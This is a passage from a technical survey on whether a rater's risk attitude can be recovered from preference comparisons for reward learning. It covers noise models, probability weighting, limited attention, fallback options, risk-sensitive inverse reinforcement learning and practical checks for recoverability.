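Comparisons of sure outcomes reveal less than comparisons of gambles. In some tasks, they reveal little beyond the order of the rewards. In others, they also reveal how far apart the rewards are, because a run can contain several of them. For example, if the values of repairs add up, a rater who prefers one complete repair to two partial ones has shown that a complete repair is worth more than twice as much as a partial one. An agent can pick the best run from the order of the runs alone if nothing in its world is random, but Skalse and colleagues note that the order is not enough when outcomes depend on chance.

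Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about people whom nobody questions at all. They imagine an observer watching a doctor decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose an unnecessary treatment costs 1 and a missed heart attack costs 9. The doctor should then treat whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least

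$$c=\frac{1}{1+9}=10\%.$$

An observer who knows each patient's chance of being sick can find the chance at which the doctor starts treating, and so learn how the doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against sending a sick one home. If every test were conclusive, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and their choices would be consistent with any *c* between 0 and 1.

The number of decisions an observer needs grows in proportion to 1/(*dε*), where *ε* is the acceptable error in *c* and *d* is the density of cases near the threshold. If a tenth as many patients have a chance close to 10%, the observer has to watch ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the observer can recover the threshold when the doctor ignores some of the evidence, under certain assumptions about which evidence the doctor might ignore. Their results still require the doctor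 to apply a fixed rule, whereas raters are inconsistent, which changes what their answers reveal.

### One choice rate, two risk attitudes

Suppose a person chooses between a sure 5 dollars and an even chance of 12 dollars or 1 dollar. Their utility for *x* dollars is 1 − e^(−*ax*), where a higher *a* means more risk aversion. They choose with logistic noise, so the probability of taking the sure amount is

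$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(10\,\big[u(5)-\tfrac12u(12)-\tfrac12u(1)\big]\Big).$$

The multiplier of 10 sets how reliably each person chooses the better option. The difference in brackets is 0.177 for both *a* = 0.33 and *a* = 1, so both people take the sure 5 dollars about 85% of the time.

Yet their attitudes to risk differ widely. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 3.02 dollars for the first person and 1.69 for the second. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on this one question would score the sure amount 1.77 higher than the gamble in both cases. Repeating the question would only make the estimate of the 85% more precise.

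The shape of the utility function causes this. The first dollar has a utility of 0.63 at *a* = 1 and 0.95 at *a* = 3. At *a* = 3, all amounts from 1 to 12 dollars therefore have utilities within 0.05 of each other, so the difference in utility between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same size. The person with *a* = 3 should have the strongest preference for the safe option, but in the model they choose it only 56% of the time.

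Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that this problem is general. The utility function above has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change the person's choices. The other standard function, a power of the amount, has constant relative risk aversion, so multiplying every outcome by the same number doesn't change them. In the 2015 working paper, they prove that with either function, and with any noise that adds independent, identically distributed errors to the expected utilities, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which further increases make a person more likely to choose the riskier option.

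The same choice rate can therefore fit two levels of risk aversion, as it does in this example. The estimates also have a ceiling. The safe option's predicted share peaks at just over 90%, when *a* is near 0.6, so if someone takes the sure 5 dollars 97% of the time, the best-fitting value is still about 0.6, however cautious they really are.

In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, people choose between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 dollar and a 10% chance of 60. With power utility, people prefer the sure amount once their coefficient of risk aversion exceeds 0.19. But above 0.75, the model predicts that they become more likely to gamble as the coefficient rises. As the payoffs grow, that turning point falls towards 0.19. A coefficient of 0.75 is not extreme, so the problem could easily affect ordinary experiments.

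A second question separates the two people in the first example. Keep the gamble and lower the sure amount to 2 dollars, which lies between their certainty equivalents:

| Question | *a* = 0.33 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 dollars, or an even chance of 12 or 1 | 85% safe | 85% safe |
| Sure 2 dollars, or an even chance of 12 or 1 | 19% safe | 62% safe |

The two people's choice rates now fall on opposite sides of one half, and would do so whatever the multiplier was. This helps because nobody knows a rater's multiplier in advance. A rater's choice rates on both questions are also enough to calculate it. Dividing the log odds from the first question by the log odds from the second cancels the multiplier and leaves −1.2 for the first person and 3.6 for the second. Among risk-averse people with this kind of utility function, every value of *a* gives a different ratio, so the ratio identifies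 *a*. Either choice rate then gives the multiplier.

### Where to put the noise

Another remedy is to change the model of how people err. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the noise on the risk parameter. Each time a person chooses, they act on a slightly different *a*, and they take the sure 5 dollars whenever that value is above 0.104, the point of indifference. A third model adds the noise to certainty equivalents, so that people misjudge the gamble's dollar value. The table compares the three models for the sure 5 dollars, using logistic errors with a scale of 0.2 on the parameter and 1 dollar on the certainty equivalent.

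| Risk aversion *a* | Noise on expected utility | Noise on the risk parameter | Noise on the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.33 | 85% | 76% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | 85% | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 56% | over 99% | 98% |

Only the first column reverses direction. The choice of noise model also affects estimates from real data. Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated the risk aversion of 253 people from an earlier experiment, and got 0.66 with noise on expected utility and 0.75 with noise on the risk-aversion parameter. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a wider gap, as the theory predicts.

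Adding noise to the parameter also has a weakness. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of 9 dollars or 1 dollar, so its expected value is 5 dollars. Every risk-averse person prefers a sure 5 dollars, so if the parameter varies only among risk-averse values, the model gives the gamble no chance of being chosen. People sometimes do choose it, so researchers often add a separate chance of a random slip.

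Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the criticism but think it asks too much. It requires more risk-averse people to choose the safer option more often for every suitably ordered pair of lotteries, and for some pairs they have no reason to. Compare these two:

- Lottery Y: an even chance of 10 dollars or 1 dollar.
- Lottery X: a 50% chance of 1 dollar, a 25% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 15.

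X is Y with some extra risk added to the good outcome, so every risk-averse person prefers Y. With the exponential utility function, someone with *a* = 0.15 values Y 39 cents more than X. The difference is 24 cents for *a* = 0.33 and about 1 cent for *a* = 1. It shrinks because extremely cautious people care about little except the worst outcome, which is 1 dollar in both lotteries. If people choose more reliably when more is at stake, the most cautious should choose Y less reliably than the moderately cautious. Keffert and Schweizer would attribute this to the pair of lotteries, which is a poor test of how risk-averse someone is, and not to the model of noise.

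They therefore require the right ordering only for pairs in which the difference in value, measured in money, rises steadily with risk aversion. These pairs include every choice between a sure amount and a gamble, as well as the questions in some widely used price lists. Adding noise to certainty equivalents meets this weaker requirement for exponential utility. For power utility, it meets the requirement when one option is a sure amount, but it can fail badly for ordinary pairs of two-outcome gambles.

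Keffert and Schweizer also found that it helps to estimate how noisy each person's choices are. When they assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, the standard model squeezed people's estimated risk aversion into a narrow range. When they estimated the noise separately for each person, the risk aversion estimates mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, reply that this flexibility doesn't remove the problem. In their example, Anne has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.8 and Bob has 0.3. Anne's choices also have half the noise variance of Bob's. The table shows how often each would take the sure amount under the standard model.

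| Sure amount, or an even chance of two others | Anne | Bob | Anne, all amounts tripled | Bob, all amounts tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or 4 and 12 dollars | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| 10, or 4 and 16 dollars | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 14, or 6 and 22 dollars | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne looks more cautious at the original stakes, but Bob looks more cautious at triple the stakes. Each pair sets a sure amount against a gamble, so these are not the awkward pairs that Keffert and Schweizer excuse. Applying the noise to certainty equivalents would prevent this particular reversal. With power utility, tripling the stakes triples the certainty equivalents, so Anne would still look more cautious. But Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with exponential or power utility, some pair of lotteries will always produce a reversal. This holds even if the noise applies to certainty equivalents, differs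 between people, and varies continuously from question to question.

They trace the problem to the utility functions themselves and recommend others that avoid it, such as a weighted mixture of two exponential functions. The problem probably matters little if a developer only wants to predict how a rater would choose between lotteries much like the ones in the questions, but a developer who extrapolates to stakes a hundred times larger could rank the raters in reverse order.

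### Recovering a whole utility curve

Chen and Liu avoid choosing between such functions. They estimate the utility of each amount separately and estimate the size of the noise at the same time. Their method makes these assumptions:

- The person has one fixed utility function over amounts from zero to some maximum, with a utility of 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top.
- The function is increasing and concave, and there is a known limit on how steep it can be.
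- Each lottery's expected utility receives an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, and the size of these errors does not vary between lotteries.
- The lotteries in the questions are varied enough. Chen and Liu prove that the estimate approaches the true function under certain conditions on them.

It is easy to see why the choice of lotteries matters. Suppose the only amounts are 0, 1, 5 and 12 dollars. The utilities of 0 and 12 are fixed at 0 and 1, which leaves three unknowns: *u*(1), *u*(5) and the multiplier *b*. Each question supplies one equation, since the log odds of a safe choice equal *b* times the difference in expected utility. These three questions are enough:

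| Question | Log odds of a safe choice | *a* = 0.33 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5, or an even chance of 12 or 1 | *b*[*u*(5) − ½ − ½*u*(1)] | 85% | 85% |
| Sure 1, or an even chance of 12 or 0 | *b*[*u*(1) − ½] | 11% | 79% |
| Sure 5, or an even chance of 12 or 0 | *b*[*u*(5) − ½] | 96% | 99% |

Subtracting the first equation from the third and doubling the result gives *b* × *u*(1). The second equation then gives *b*, and the third gives *u*(5). For the first person, *u*(1) is 0.29 and *u*(5) is 0.82. For the second, they are 0.63 and 0.99. The calculation does not assume an exponential curve. But if all three questions had been rewordings of the first, no number of answers would have been enough to determine these values.

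The assumption of concavity is somewhat questionable in this setting. It makes good use of scarce data if the rater is risk-averse, but if the rater likes risk, the method will wrongly estimate that they are risk-neutral or risk-averse. The assumption that noise is equal across lotteries is also doubtful, given Shubatt and Yang's evidence that people answer some comparisons much less consistently than others. Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision-maker, which would not have shown this variation in consistency.

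### Different causes, identical answers

Everything so far supposes that people weight probabilities correctly. If they may not, a curved utility function can be impossible to distinguish from probability weighting. Consider gambles that pay *x* dollars with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. For the person with square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is

$$\big(p\sqrt{x}\big)^2=p^2x.$$

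Someone who values every dollar equally but treats a probability *p* as *p*² also has a certainty equivalent of *p*²*x*. The two people agree about every gamble with a single prize, so no amount of data on such gambles can show whether a person dislikes risk because of how they value money or how they treat chances.

A gamble with two prizes distinguishes the two people. For an even chance of 100 or 36 dollars, the person with square-root utility has a certainty equivalent of (½ × 10 + ½ × 6)² = 64 dollars. The other person counts the guaranteed 36 dollars in full and gives a weight of ¼ to the extra 64, so their certainty equivalent is 36 + ¼ × 64 = 52 dollars. The trade-off method also uses gambles with two prizes, and it avoids the problem by making the weights cancel.

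The source of a rater's caution affects what a policy should do. If the caution comes from how the rater values outcomes, a developer will probably want the policy to share it. Caution that comes from squaring a stated probability looks more like an error.

Pooling the choices of many raters makes the causes still harder to separate. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximizes expected utility, a population's choice frequencies determine how common each risk attitude is. But *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) points out that with no restriction on preferences, different mixtures of people can always produce the same frequencies.

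*Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows that populations with different risk attitudes can have the same split of answers to every question, even after a modest departure from expected utility. Suppose there are three prizes and two ways of weighing the middle one. In one population, half the people always use the first way and half the second. In the other, half use the first way for lotteries better than the middle prize and the second way for worse ones, while the other half do the opposite. Both populations split the same way on any single question. Lin also constructs choice frequencies that fit expected utility perfectly although nobody in the population satisfies it.

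Tracking each person's answers across questions can solve this. In Lin's example, asking each person one question about good lotteries and another about poor ones would show whether individuals answer both in the same way. Preference datasets that discard the rater's identity don't allow this comparison.

Raters may also fail to notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a rater's choice as

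$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta.$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give to it, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option or the longer one. Suppose raters choose the bold patch over the cautious one 70% of the time, so the log odds are 0.85. Very different raters could have produced that figure:

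| What the raters are like | Default η | Attention β | Difference in value Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They slightly prefer the bold patch and look carefully | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| They would strongly prefer the bold patch but barely look | 0 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| They would prefer the cautious patch but tend to pick whichever changes more code | 1.35 | 1 | −0.5 |

Xing proves that if the default and the attention can differ from pair to pair, any values can fit the choice frequencies. Even with no defaults, the frequencies reveal only which option in each pair is better. They don't reveal the spacing between the options' values, which a policy's attitude to risk depends on. More labels of the same kind do not reveal it either. The labels are also less informative than they look, since even a developer who knows the level of attention needs about four times as many when attention halves.

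This is a serious worry for rare failures. A 1% chance of a broken checkout page may be easy to miss in a long test report. Raters who miss it will look tolerant of risk, and a reward model can't distinguish them from raters who saw it and didn't mind.

The theorem is strong because it allows so much freedom. A developer who could assume equal attention across a set of similar questions, or who randomised the order of the options to cancel a habit of picking the first, would recover a good deal about the risk attitude. Xing found some evidence that real votes do not fit a single set of scores. In 15,001 votes comparing pairs of chatbots, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, when sampling noise alone would give about 2.5%. But the votes mixed many people and many kinds of prompt, which could also produce circles, so they don't show that attention was the cause.

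### Fallbacks that hide caution

A rater who expects someone to deal with a bad outcome can look bolder than they are, even if they see everything and weigh it correctly. Suppose a broken checkout page is worth 0 to a rater, a partial repair 0.7 and a complete repair 1. They should choose a bold patch, which either repairs the page completely or breaks it, over a certain partial repair only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 70%. Now suppose they know that an engineer can restore the old page, worth 0.4, if the patch fails. The bold patch is then worth *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.7 when *p* is above 50%.

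Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, prove that gaining a fallback of this kind always makes a person's choices less risk-averse, as long as the fallback is independent of the lottery. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, any reduction in risk aversion could have come from a fallback. Choices among lotteries therefore set a lower limit on a person's underlying risk aversion but no upper limit, and they reveal practically nothing about the fallback itself.

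With exponential utility and a particular distribution of fallbacks, the relation is a subtraction:

$$\text{observed risk aversion}=\text{underlying risk aversion}-\lambda,$$

where λ is larger for better fallbacks. An observed value of 0.33 could belong to someone with an underlying value of 0.33 and no fallback, or to someone with an underlying value of 1 and a fallback with λ = 0.67. The two people from the noisy example have become indistinguishable again, this time without any noise, and no choice of lotteries will separate them while the fallback stays in place.

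A 50% threshold is right if the engineer will always be there to undo a failed patch. It can do harm if developers train the policy on judgements of reversible actions and then let it take irreversible ones.

### Inferring a risk attitude from behaviour

Developers can also learn from what people do, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. This usually assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Under that assumption, a driver who slows down early seems to assign a very large negative reward to collisions, when they may just dislike risk.

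In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) model a driver who can be risk-averse. The driver considers a set of possible probabilities for what might happen and plans for the worst of them. With a small set, the driver is nearly risk-neutral, and becomes more cautious as the set grows. Ten people played a driving game in which they followed an erratic car. Using a minute of data from each person, the method could imitate driving styles from very cautious to risk-neutral, and it predicted the drivers' behavior better than a risk-neutral model did.

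Singh and colleagues chose this model partly because of a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn when red wins and also when black wins. No utility for the prize can explain both choices, but planning for the worst can, because the unknown urn might hold few balls of the winning colour.

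The model does not separate a dislike of risk from uncertainty about the odds, since both enlarge the set of probabilities. A driver who hates small risks of a collision could behave identically to one who overestimates those risks. The model also implies that doubling the size of every outcome leaves choices unchanged, so it cannot represent someone who grows more cautious as the stakes rise.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fit value functions like those of prospect theory, in which losses can count for more than gains. They note that when there are only two possible events, the way their model combines outcomes can also capture distorted probabilities. A good fit in such a task would not show whether the choices reflected how people value outcomes or how they distort probabilities.

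In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe the task with a reward function, which gives what the agent collects at each step, and the attitude to risk with a utility function, which applies to the total at the end. Past winnings can therefore affect later choices. Someone who already has 1,000 euros might give up a sure 50 for a chance of 150, but refuse the same gamble with nothing in hand. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their own laboratory what they would do in a small five-step task. Ten chose differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already collected, so a model in which choices depend only on the present situation would mispredict them.

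Even if the reward function is known, behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly but lead to entirely different actions when the odds or the rewards change. Observing behaviour in every possible environment would leave only one utility function.

Observing an agent in several environments helps to measure its utilities because each environment is, in effect, another question. If the agent takes a certain partial repair over a bold patch with a 60% chance of success, the partial repair has a utility of at least 0.6. If it chooses the bold patch in another environment where the chance is 80%, the utility is at most 0.8. A third environment with a 70% chance would halve that range. Ten environments that all offered a 60% chance would show no more than the first one did.

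Skalse and colleagues find a related problem when the rewards are unknown. A gamble with even odds that pays 11 or −10 averages 0.5, and so does one that pays 1 or 0, so a risk-neutral agent treats them alike. If the chance of winning rises to 80%, the averages become 6.8 and 0.8, and the same agent, offered a safe 2 instead, should take the first gamble and refuse the second. A reward function learned at even odds can therefore fail completely at other odds. Finding a gamble's average value at both odds gives two equations for its two payoffs, which is enough to recover them.

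Learning the reward and the utility together is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli leave it to later work. Suppose a person finds 25 dollars as good as an even chance of 100 dollars. Their reward might be the number of dollars, with a square-root utility for the total. Or each prize might give them a reward equal to its square root, with no aversion to risk in the total reward. Both explanations predict the same choices in any gamble for a single prize, but they can differ when the choice involves no chance. Offered either one prize of 100 dollars or two prizes of 50, the first person is indifferent, because the totals are equal. The second prefers the two prizes, which give a reward of about 7.1 each, or 14.1 in total, compared with 10 for the single prize.

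## How can one tell whether a particular rater's risk attitude is recoverable?

A developer who has fifty answers from one rater may be unable to recover that rater's risk attitude, even if unlimited answers would identify it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show in *Recovering utility* (2023) that identifiability in the usual sense does not guarantee recovery from a finite experiment. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that estimates approach the true preference as noisy answers accumulate, but it does not establish how close an estimate from fifty answers would be.

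Five checks can help show whether a particular rater's risk attitude is recoverable. They come from separate literatures in economics, psychology and statistics, and nobody seems to have tested them as a sequence.

| Check | What it detects | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some of the questions | Noise in the answers | The rater has no firm preference, or isn't paying attention |
| Ask questions in which one option is better in every respect | Slips and misunderstandings | Some answers have nothing to do with risk |
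| Vary the lotteries | Attitudes that would give identical answers | The questions need changing, whatever the rater is like |
| Simulate raters with known attitudes | Errors in the method, or too few answers | The estimate may be wrong even if the model fits well |
| Predict answers in a format left out of the fitting | An attitude that exists in only one format | The estimate describes one kind of answer |

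### How noise passes for a risk attitude

The first two checks matter because careless answers can look like cautious ones. Suppose a price list has ten rows, and a risk-neutral rater should pick the safe option in three of them. The rater errs 20% of the time in every row. The expected number of safe choices is

$$3\times 0.8+7\times 0.2=3.8,$$

so anyone who counts safe choices will think the rater is risk-averse. On a list where seven safe choices are right, the expected number is 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2, and the same rater looks risk-seeking. Errors move the count towards five because the more common kind of row gives more chances to err.

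Collecting more data of the same kind makes a bias easier to mistake for real caution. The count from a single list has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is enough to hide a bias of 0.8. Averaging ten lists cuts the standard deviation to 0.4 but leaves the bias unchanged.

*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) showed that noise can create a false link between cognitive ability and risk-taking. Earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes two price lists with ten rows each. A risk-neutral person would make two safe choices on the first list and five on the second, and a moderately risk-averse person would make more on each. Errors should therefore add safe choices on the first list and remove them on the second.

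In the working paper, Andersson and colleagues report results for 905 people who completed both lists. Cognitive ability correlated −0.12 with risk aversion on the first list and +0.08 on the second. These correlations are small, but higher ability can't make the same people both less and more risk averse. When the researchers let the amount of noise vary with ability, the link between ability and risk aversion disappeared, and people with lower ability made noisier choices.

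Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, found an average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, across 30 studies with 18,422 participants. But the correlation differed by about 0.26 between lists of choices where the risky option always had the higher expected value and lists where it never did, as one would expect if decision errors were producing the correlation.

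In one list they reproduce, each row offers a choice between a 50% chance of 300 dollars and a sure amount, which rises from 0 to 190 dollars in steps of 10. Someone who answered all 20 rows by tossing a coin would take the gamble about ten times. A consistent person who valued the gamble at 95 dollars, well below its expected value of 150, would also take it ten times.

A constant 20% error rate is a simplification because people err more when the options are close in value. Those errors fall on both sides of the row where the person should switch, so they partly cancel, and the bias in real data is probably smaller than in the example.

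### Repeated questions and obvious ones

Repeating questions gives an estimate of the error rate. If a rater errs with probability *e* each time, independently, two answers to the same question agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2.$$

An error rate of 20% gives 68% agreement. The agreement of 75–85% that Chen and Liu cite would correspond to error rates of about 15% down to 8%. Once the error rate is known, a developer can correct the count of safe choices. With *n* rows,

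$$\text{right number of safe choices}=\frac{\text{expected count}-ne}{1-2e}.$$

For the two lists above, this gives (3.8 − 2)/0.6 = 3 and (6.2 − 2)/0.6 = 7.

Repeated questions should be spaced well apart, since a rater who remembers the first answer may just give it again. They should include both easy and close questions. A rater who changes answers only when the options are nearly equal may still have a stable preference. One who changes answers just as often when one option should be far better probably isn't responding to the amounts.

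Repeating questions does not reveal habits, because a rater who always switches in the middle of a list will give the same answers each time. Using two lists on which the same risk attitude implies different switching rows will expose the habit. A consistent risk-neutral rater would make three safe choices on one list above and seven on the other, a difference of four. With 20% errors, the expected difference shrinks to 2.4, and a habit of switching in the middle reduces it to zero. Similar counts on the two lists are therefore a bad sign, even though they look like consistency. If the counts are similar, high agreement on repeated questions would suggest a habit, and low agreement would suggest noise.

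The second check uses questions that raters should answer the same way whatever their risk attitude. A developer could offer the same bold patch twice, once with a 10% chance of breaking the checkout page and once with a 20% chance. Nobody who wants the page to work should pick the second. The first row of the 300-dollar list is also such a question, because it offers a choice between a 50% chance of 300 dollars and a guaranteed 0 dollars.

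Switching back and forth on a price list is a similar warning sign. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe a sample of 672 students in Zurich in which 5.7% switched more than once. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to do this.

Asking a rater a few obvious questions is a weak test of reliability. A rater who slips 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of answering ten correctly, and a perfect score on twenty only rules out slip rates above about 14%. Raters also probably slip less often on obvious questions than on real ones, because people waver more when options are hard to compare. This check can therefore disqualify a rater, but passing it doesn't show that their other answers are reliable.

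### Lotteries that separate the causes

A developer can do the third check before asking raters anything, by working out whether raters with different attitudes would answer the planned questions differently. In the earlier pair, the rater with square-root utility values an even chance of 100 or 36 dollars at 64 dollars, while the rater who squares every probability values it at 52 dollars. If they can choose between this gamble and 58 dollars for certain, the first should take the gamble and the second should take the 58 dollars.

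The noisier the answers, the more questions the developer must ask. Suppose each person misjudges the gamble's value by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The first person then takes the gamble 73% of the time and the second 27%. The majority of 11 answers would identify the right person about 95% of the time. Even a thousand answers about single-prize gambles would not help the developer tell the two people apart.

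*Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that the choice of lotteries also affects which theory seems to fit best. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of answers they can produce for a given set of lotteries, so one may fit better just because it is more flexible on those questions. The paper leaves loss aversion out of its models because none of its lotteries combines a possible gain with a possible loss. Similarly, to learn how a rater weighs new faults against repaired ones, a developer needs to ask about some patches that could either introduce a fault or repair one.

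### Simulated raters with known attitudes

Even well-chosen lotteries may not be enough if the answers are few and noisy. Statisticians test for this with a parameter-recovery simulation:

1. Choose a risk attitude and a noise level, preferably the noise level that the repeated questions suggest.
2. Simulate a rater with those characteristics answering the planned questions, the planned number of times.
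3. Estimate the simulated rater's attitude as if the answers had come from a person.
4. Compare the estimate with the attitude chosen at the start, and repeat the whole exercise many times with different attitudes.

Simulating raters with known risk aversion, then estimating it from their answers, would have exposed the earlier problem in which people with risk aversion of 0.33 and 1 both took a sure 5 dollars about 85% of the time. If that were the only question, simulated raters with a true value of 1 could just as easily be estimated at 0.33.

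A method may recover one characteristic well and another not at all. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* simulated 1,000 participants with noise matched to that of real ones. The correlations between the true and recovered values of three parameters were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. That study was about motivation, but the same problem occurs in risk models. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a recovery study of prospect theory in which loss aversion was hard to estimate because it overlapped with another parameter for how people value losses.

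The developer can test whether the method confuses two causes by varying one at a time. *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys*, a study of monkeys choosing between juice rewards, simulated five sets of choices that differed only in utility and five that differed only in probability weighting, then checked the estimates of both.

Simulating answers and analysing them with the same model can show only that the method works when that model is right. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* used a harder test. It simulated people whose risk attitude changed from choice to choice, then fitted a model in which the attitude was fixed and only the responses were noisy. A developer could similarly simulate raters whose prices drift towards the middle of the scale, then see what risk attitudes a model without drift estimates for them.

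Analysing all the raters together can help when each has given only a few answers. According to *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, this makes estimates of individual risk parameters significantly more reliable. But it also moves each estimate towards the group's average, so a rater with an unusual attitude and few answers will look more ordinary than they are. The simulation should therefore include some unusual raters.

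### Recovering reliability but not utilities

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives a detailed example of partial recovery. Its simulated agents choose between options without being told the probabilities. Each agent has beliefs about which outcomes are likely, utilities for those outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sensitivity, which is the multiplier from the earlier examples of noisy choice. An agent with a higher sensitivity more reliably picks the option with the higher expected utility.

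The method recovered sensitivity well, with 90% intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. Beliefs and utilities were still poorly determined, because an agent that thinks a good outcome is likely and values it moderately can behave almost exactly like one that thinks it less likely and values it more.

Adding lotteries with known probabilities should help separate the agent's utilities from its beliefs, since the expected utilities of these lotteries don't depend on its beliefs. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such lotteries identifies the utilities. With three outcomes, the set needs at least three lotteries, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

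Including choices with known probabilities helped very little in practice. Helzner compared 50 choices without stated probabilities with another 50, of which 25 had known probabilities. The second set narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only about 0.8%, and it did not make the estimates measurably more accurate or improve the estimate of sensitivity. By contrast, doubling the number of choices without stated probabilities from 25 to 50 cut the error in sensitivity by 27%.

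Known probabilities may matter more than they appeared to in the simulation, because the typical simulated agent chose too erratically to reveal much about its utilities, whatever the question. It had a sensitivity of 1, so it would pick the best possible outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. If two options differed by 0.2 in expected utility, it would pick the better one 55% of the time.

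A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a rater compares a certain middle outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, and the developer keeps the gambles close to the rater's point of indifference. After *n* answers, the standard error of the middle outcome's utility is roughly

$$\frac{2}{\text{sensitivity}\times\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 25 answers and a sensitivity of 1, the error in an estimated utility is 0.4, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. With a sensitivity of 20, it is 0.02. Helzner's analysis of language models that sort insurance claims starts from a typical sensitivity of about 20. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about a reliable rater from 25 well-chosen lotteries. The developer should estimate sensitivity first, then calculate how many lotteries it would take to estimate the utilities.

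### Testing choices against prices

In the last check, the developer estimates the rater's attitude from one format, such as choices, and uses it to predict their answers in another, such as prices. The predictions should be more accurate than those based on the average rater, or the developer has learned nothing about this particular rater. They should also be nearly as accurate as the rater is consistent, because noise in the rater's answers limits how well any model can predict them.

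The format held out for testing should be quite different from the ones used for fitting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated language models' preferences from 15 standard tests and from three games about shared resources. Models fitted to behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in the others, but preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. The preferences concerned fairness and the environment, so this isn't evidence about risk attitudes, but it does show that accurate predictions between similar tasks don't guarantee accurate predictions between different ones.

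A developer can also check a rater's choices and prices against the earlier rule, which doesn't require estimating a utility function. If the rater has one stable preference and makes symmetric errors, most of their choices and most of their prices must favour the same option. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that testing this on an individual would take many repeated answers, but they don't say how many.

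Suppose the rater repeatedly chooses between a lottery and a sure 10 dollars, and also prices the lottery the same number of times. A price below 10 dollars counts in favour of the sure amount. To reject the hypothesis that the rater has a single stable preference, the developer needs a significant majority for the sure amount in one format and for the lottery in the other, each at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Requiring both keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5%. The table gives the number of answers needed for a chance of roughly 80% or better of detecting a real conflict.

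| Choices that favour the sure amount | Prices that favour the sure amount | Answers needed in each format |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11 |
| 80% | 20% | 23 |
| 70% | 30% | About 50 |
| 60% | 40% | About 210 |

With 23 answers in each format, for example, the rater would have to favour the sure amount in at least 16 choices and at most 7 prices, or the reverse. Detecting a strong conflict therefore takes 22 to 46 answers about a single lottery, which is tedious but possible. Detecting a mild one takes more than 400, which few raters would tolerate.

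The sure amount must also lie between the lottery values that the two formats imply. If a rater's choices imply that the lottery is worth 8 dollars and their prices imply 12, a sure 10 dollars can reveal the conflict. With a sure 15 dollars, both shares would favour the sure amount, so the rater would pass despite the conflict.

Estimating the lottery's value separately from each format takes fewer answers. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 dollars in choices and 2 dollars in prices, as in the earlier example. About 15 answers in each format would then give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 8 and 12 dollars, if the sure amounts in the choices vary around the rater's point of indifference.

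A failure does not prove that the rater has two preferences. A rater with one preference would also fail both versions of the test if their prices drifted towards the middle of the scale, because such errors are not symmetric. The practical consequence is similar, because an attitude estimated from this rater's choices will not predict their prices unless the developer also models the drift.

### Three verdicts

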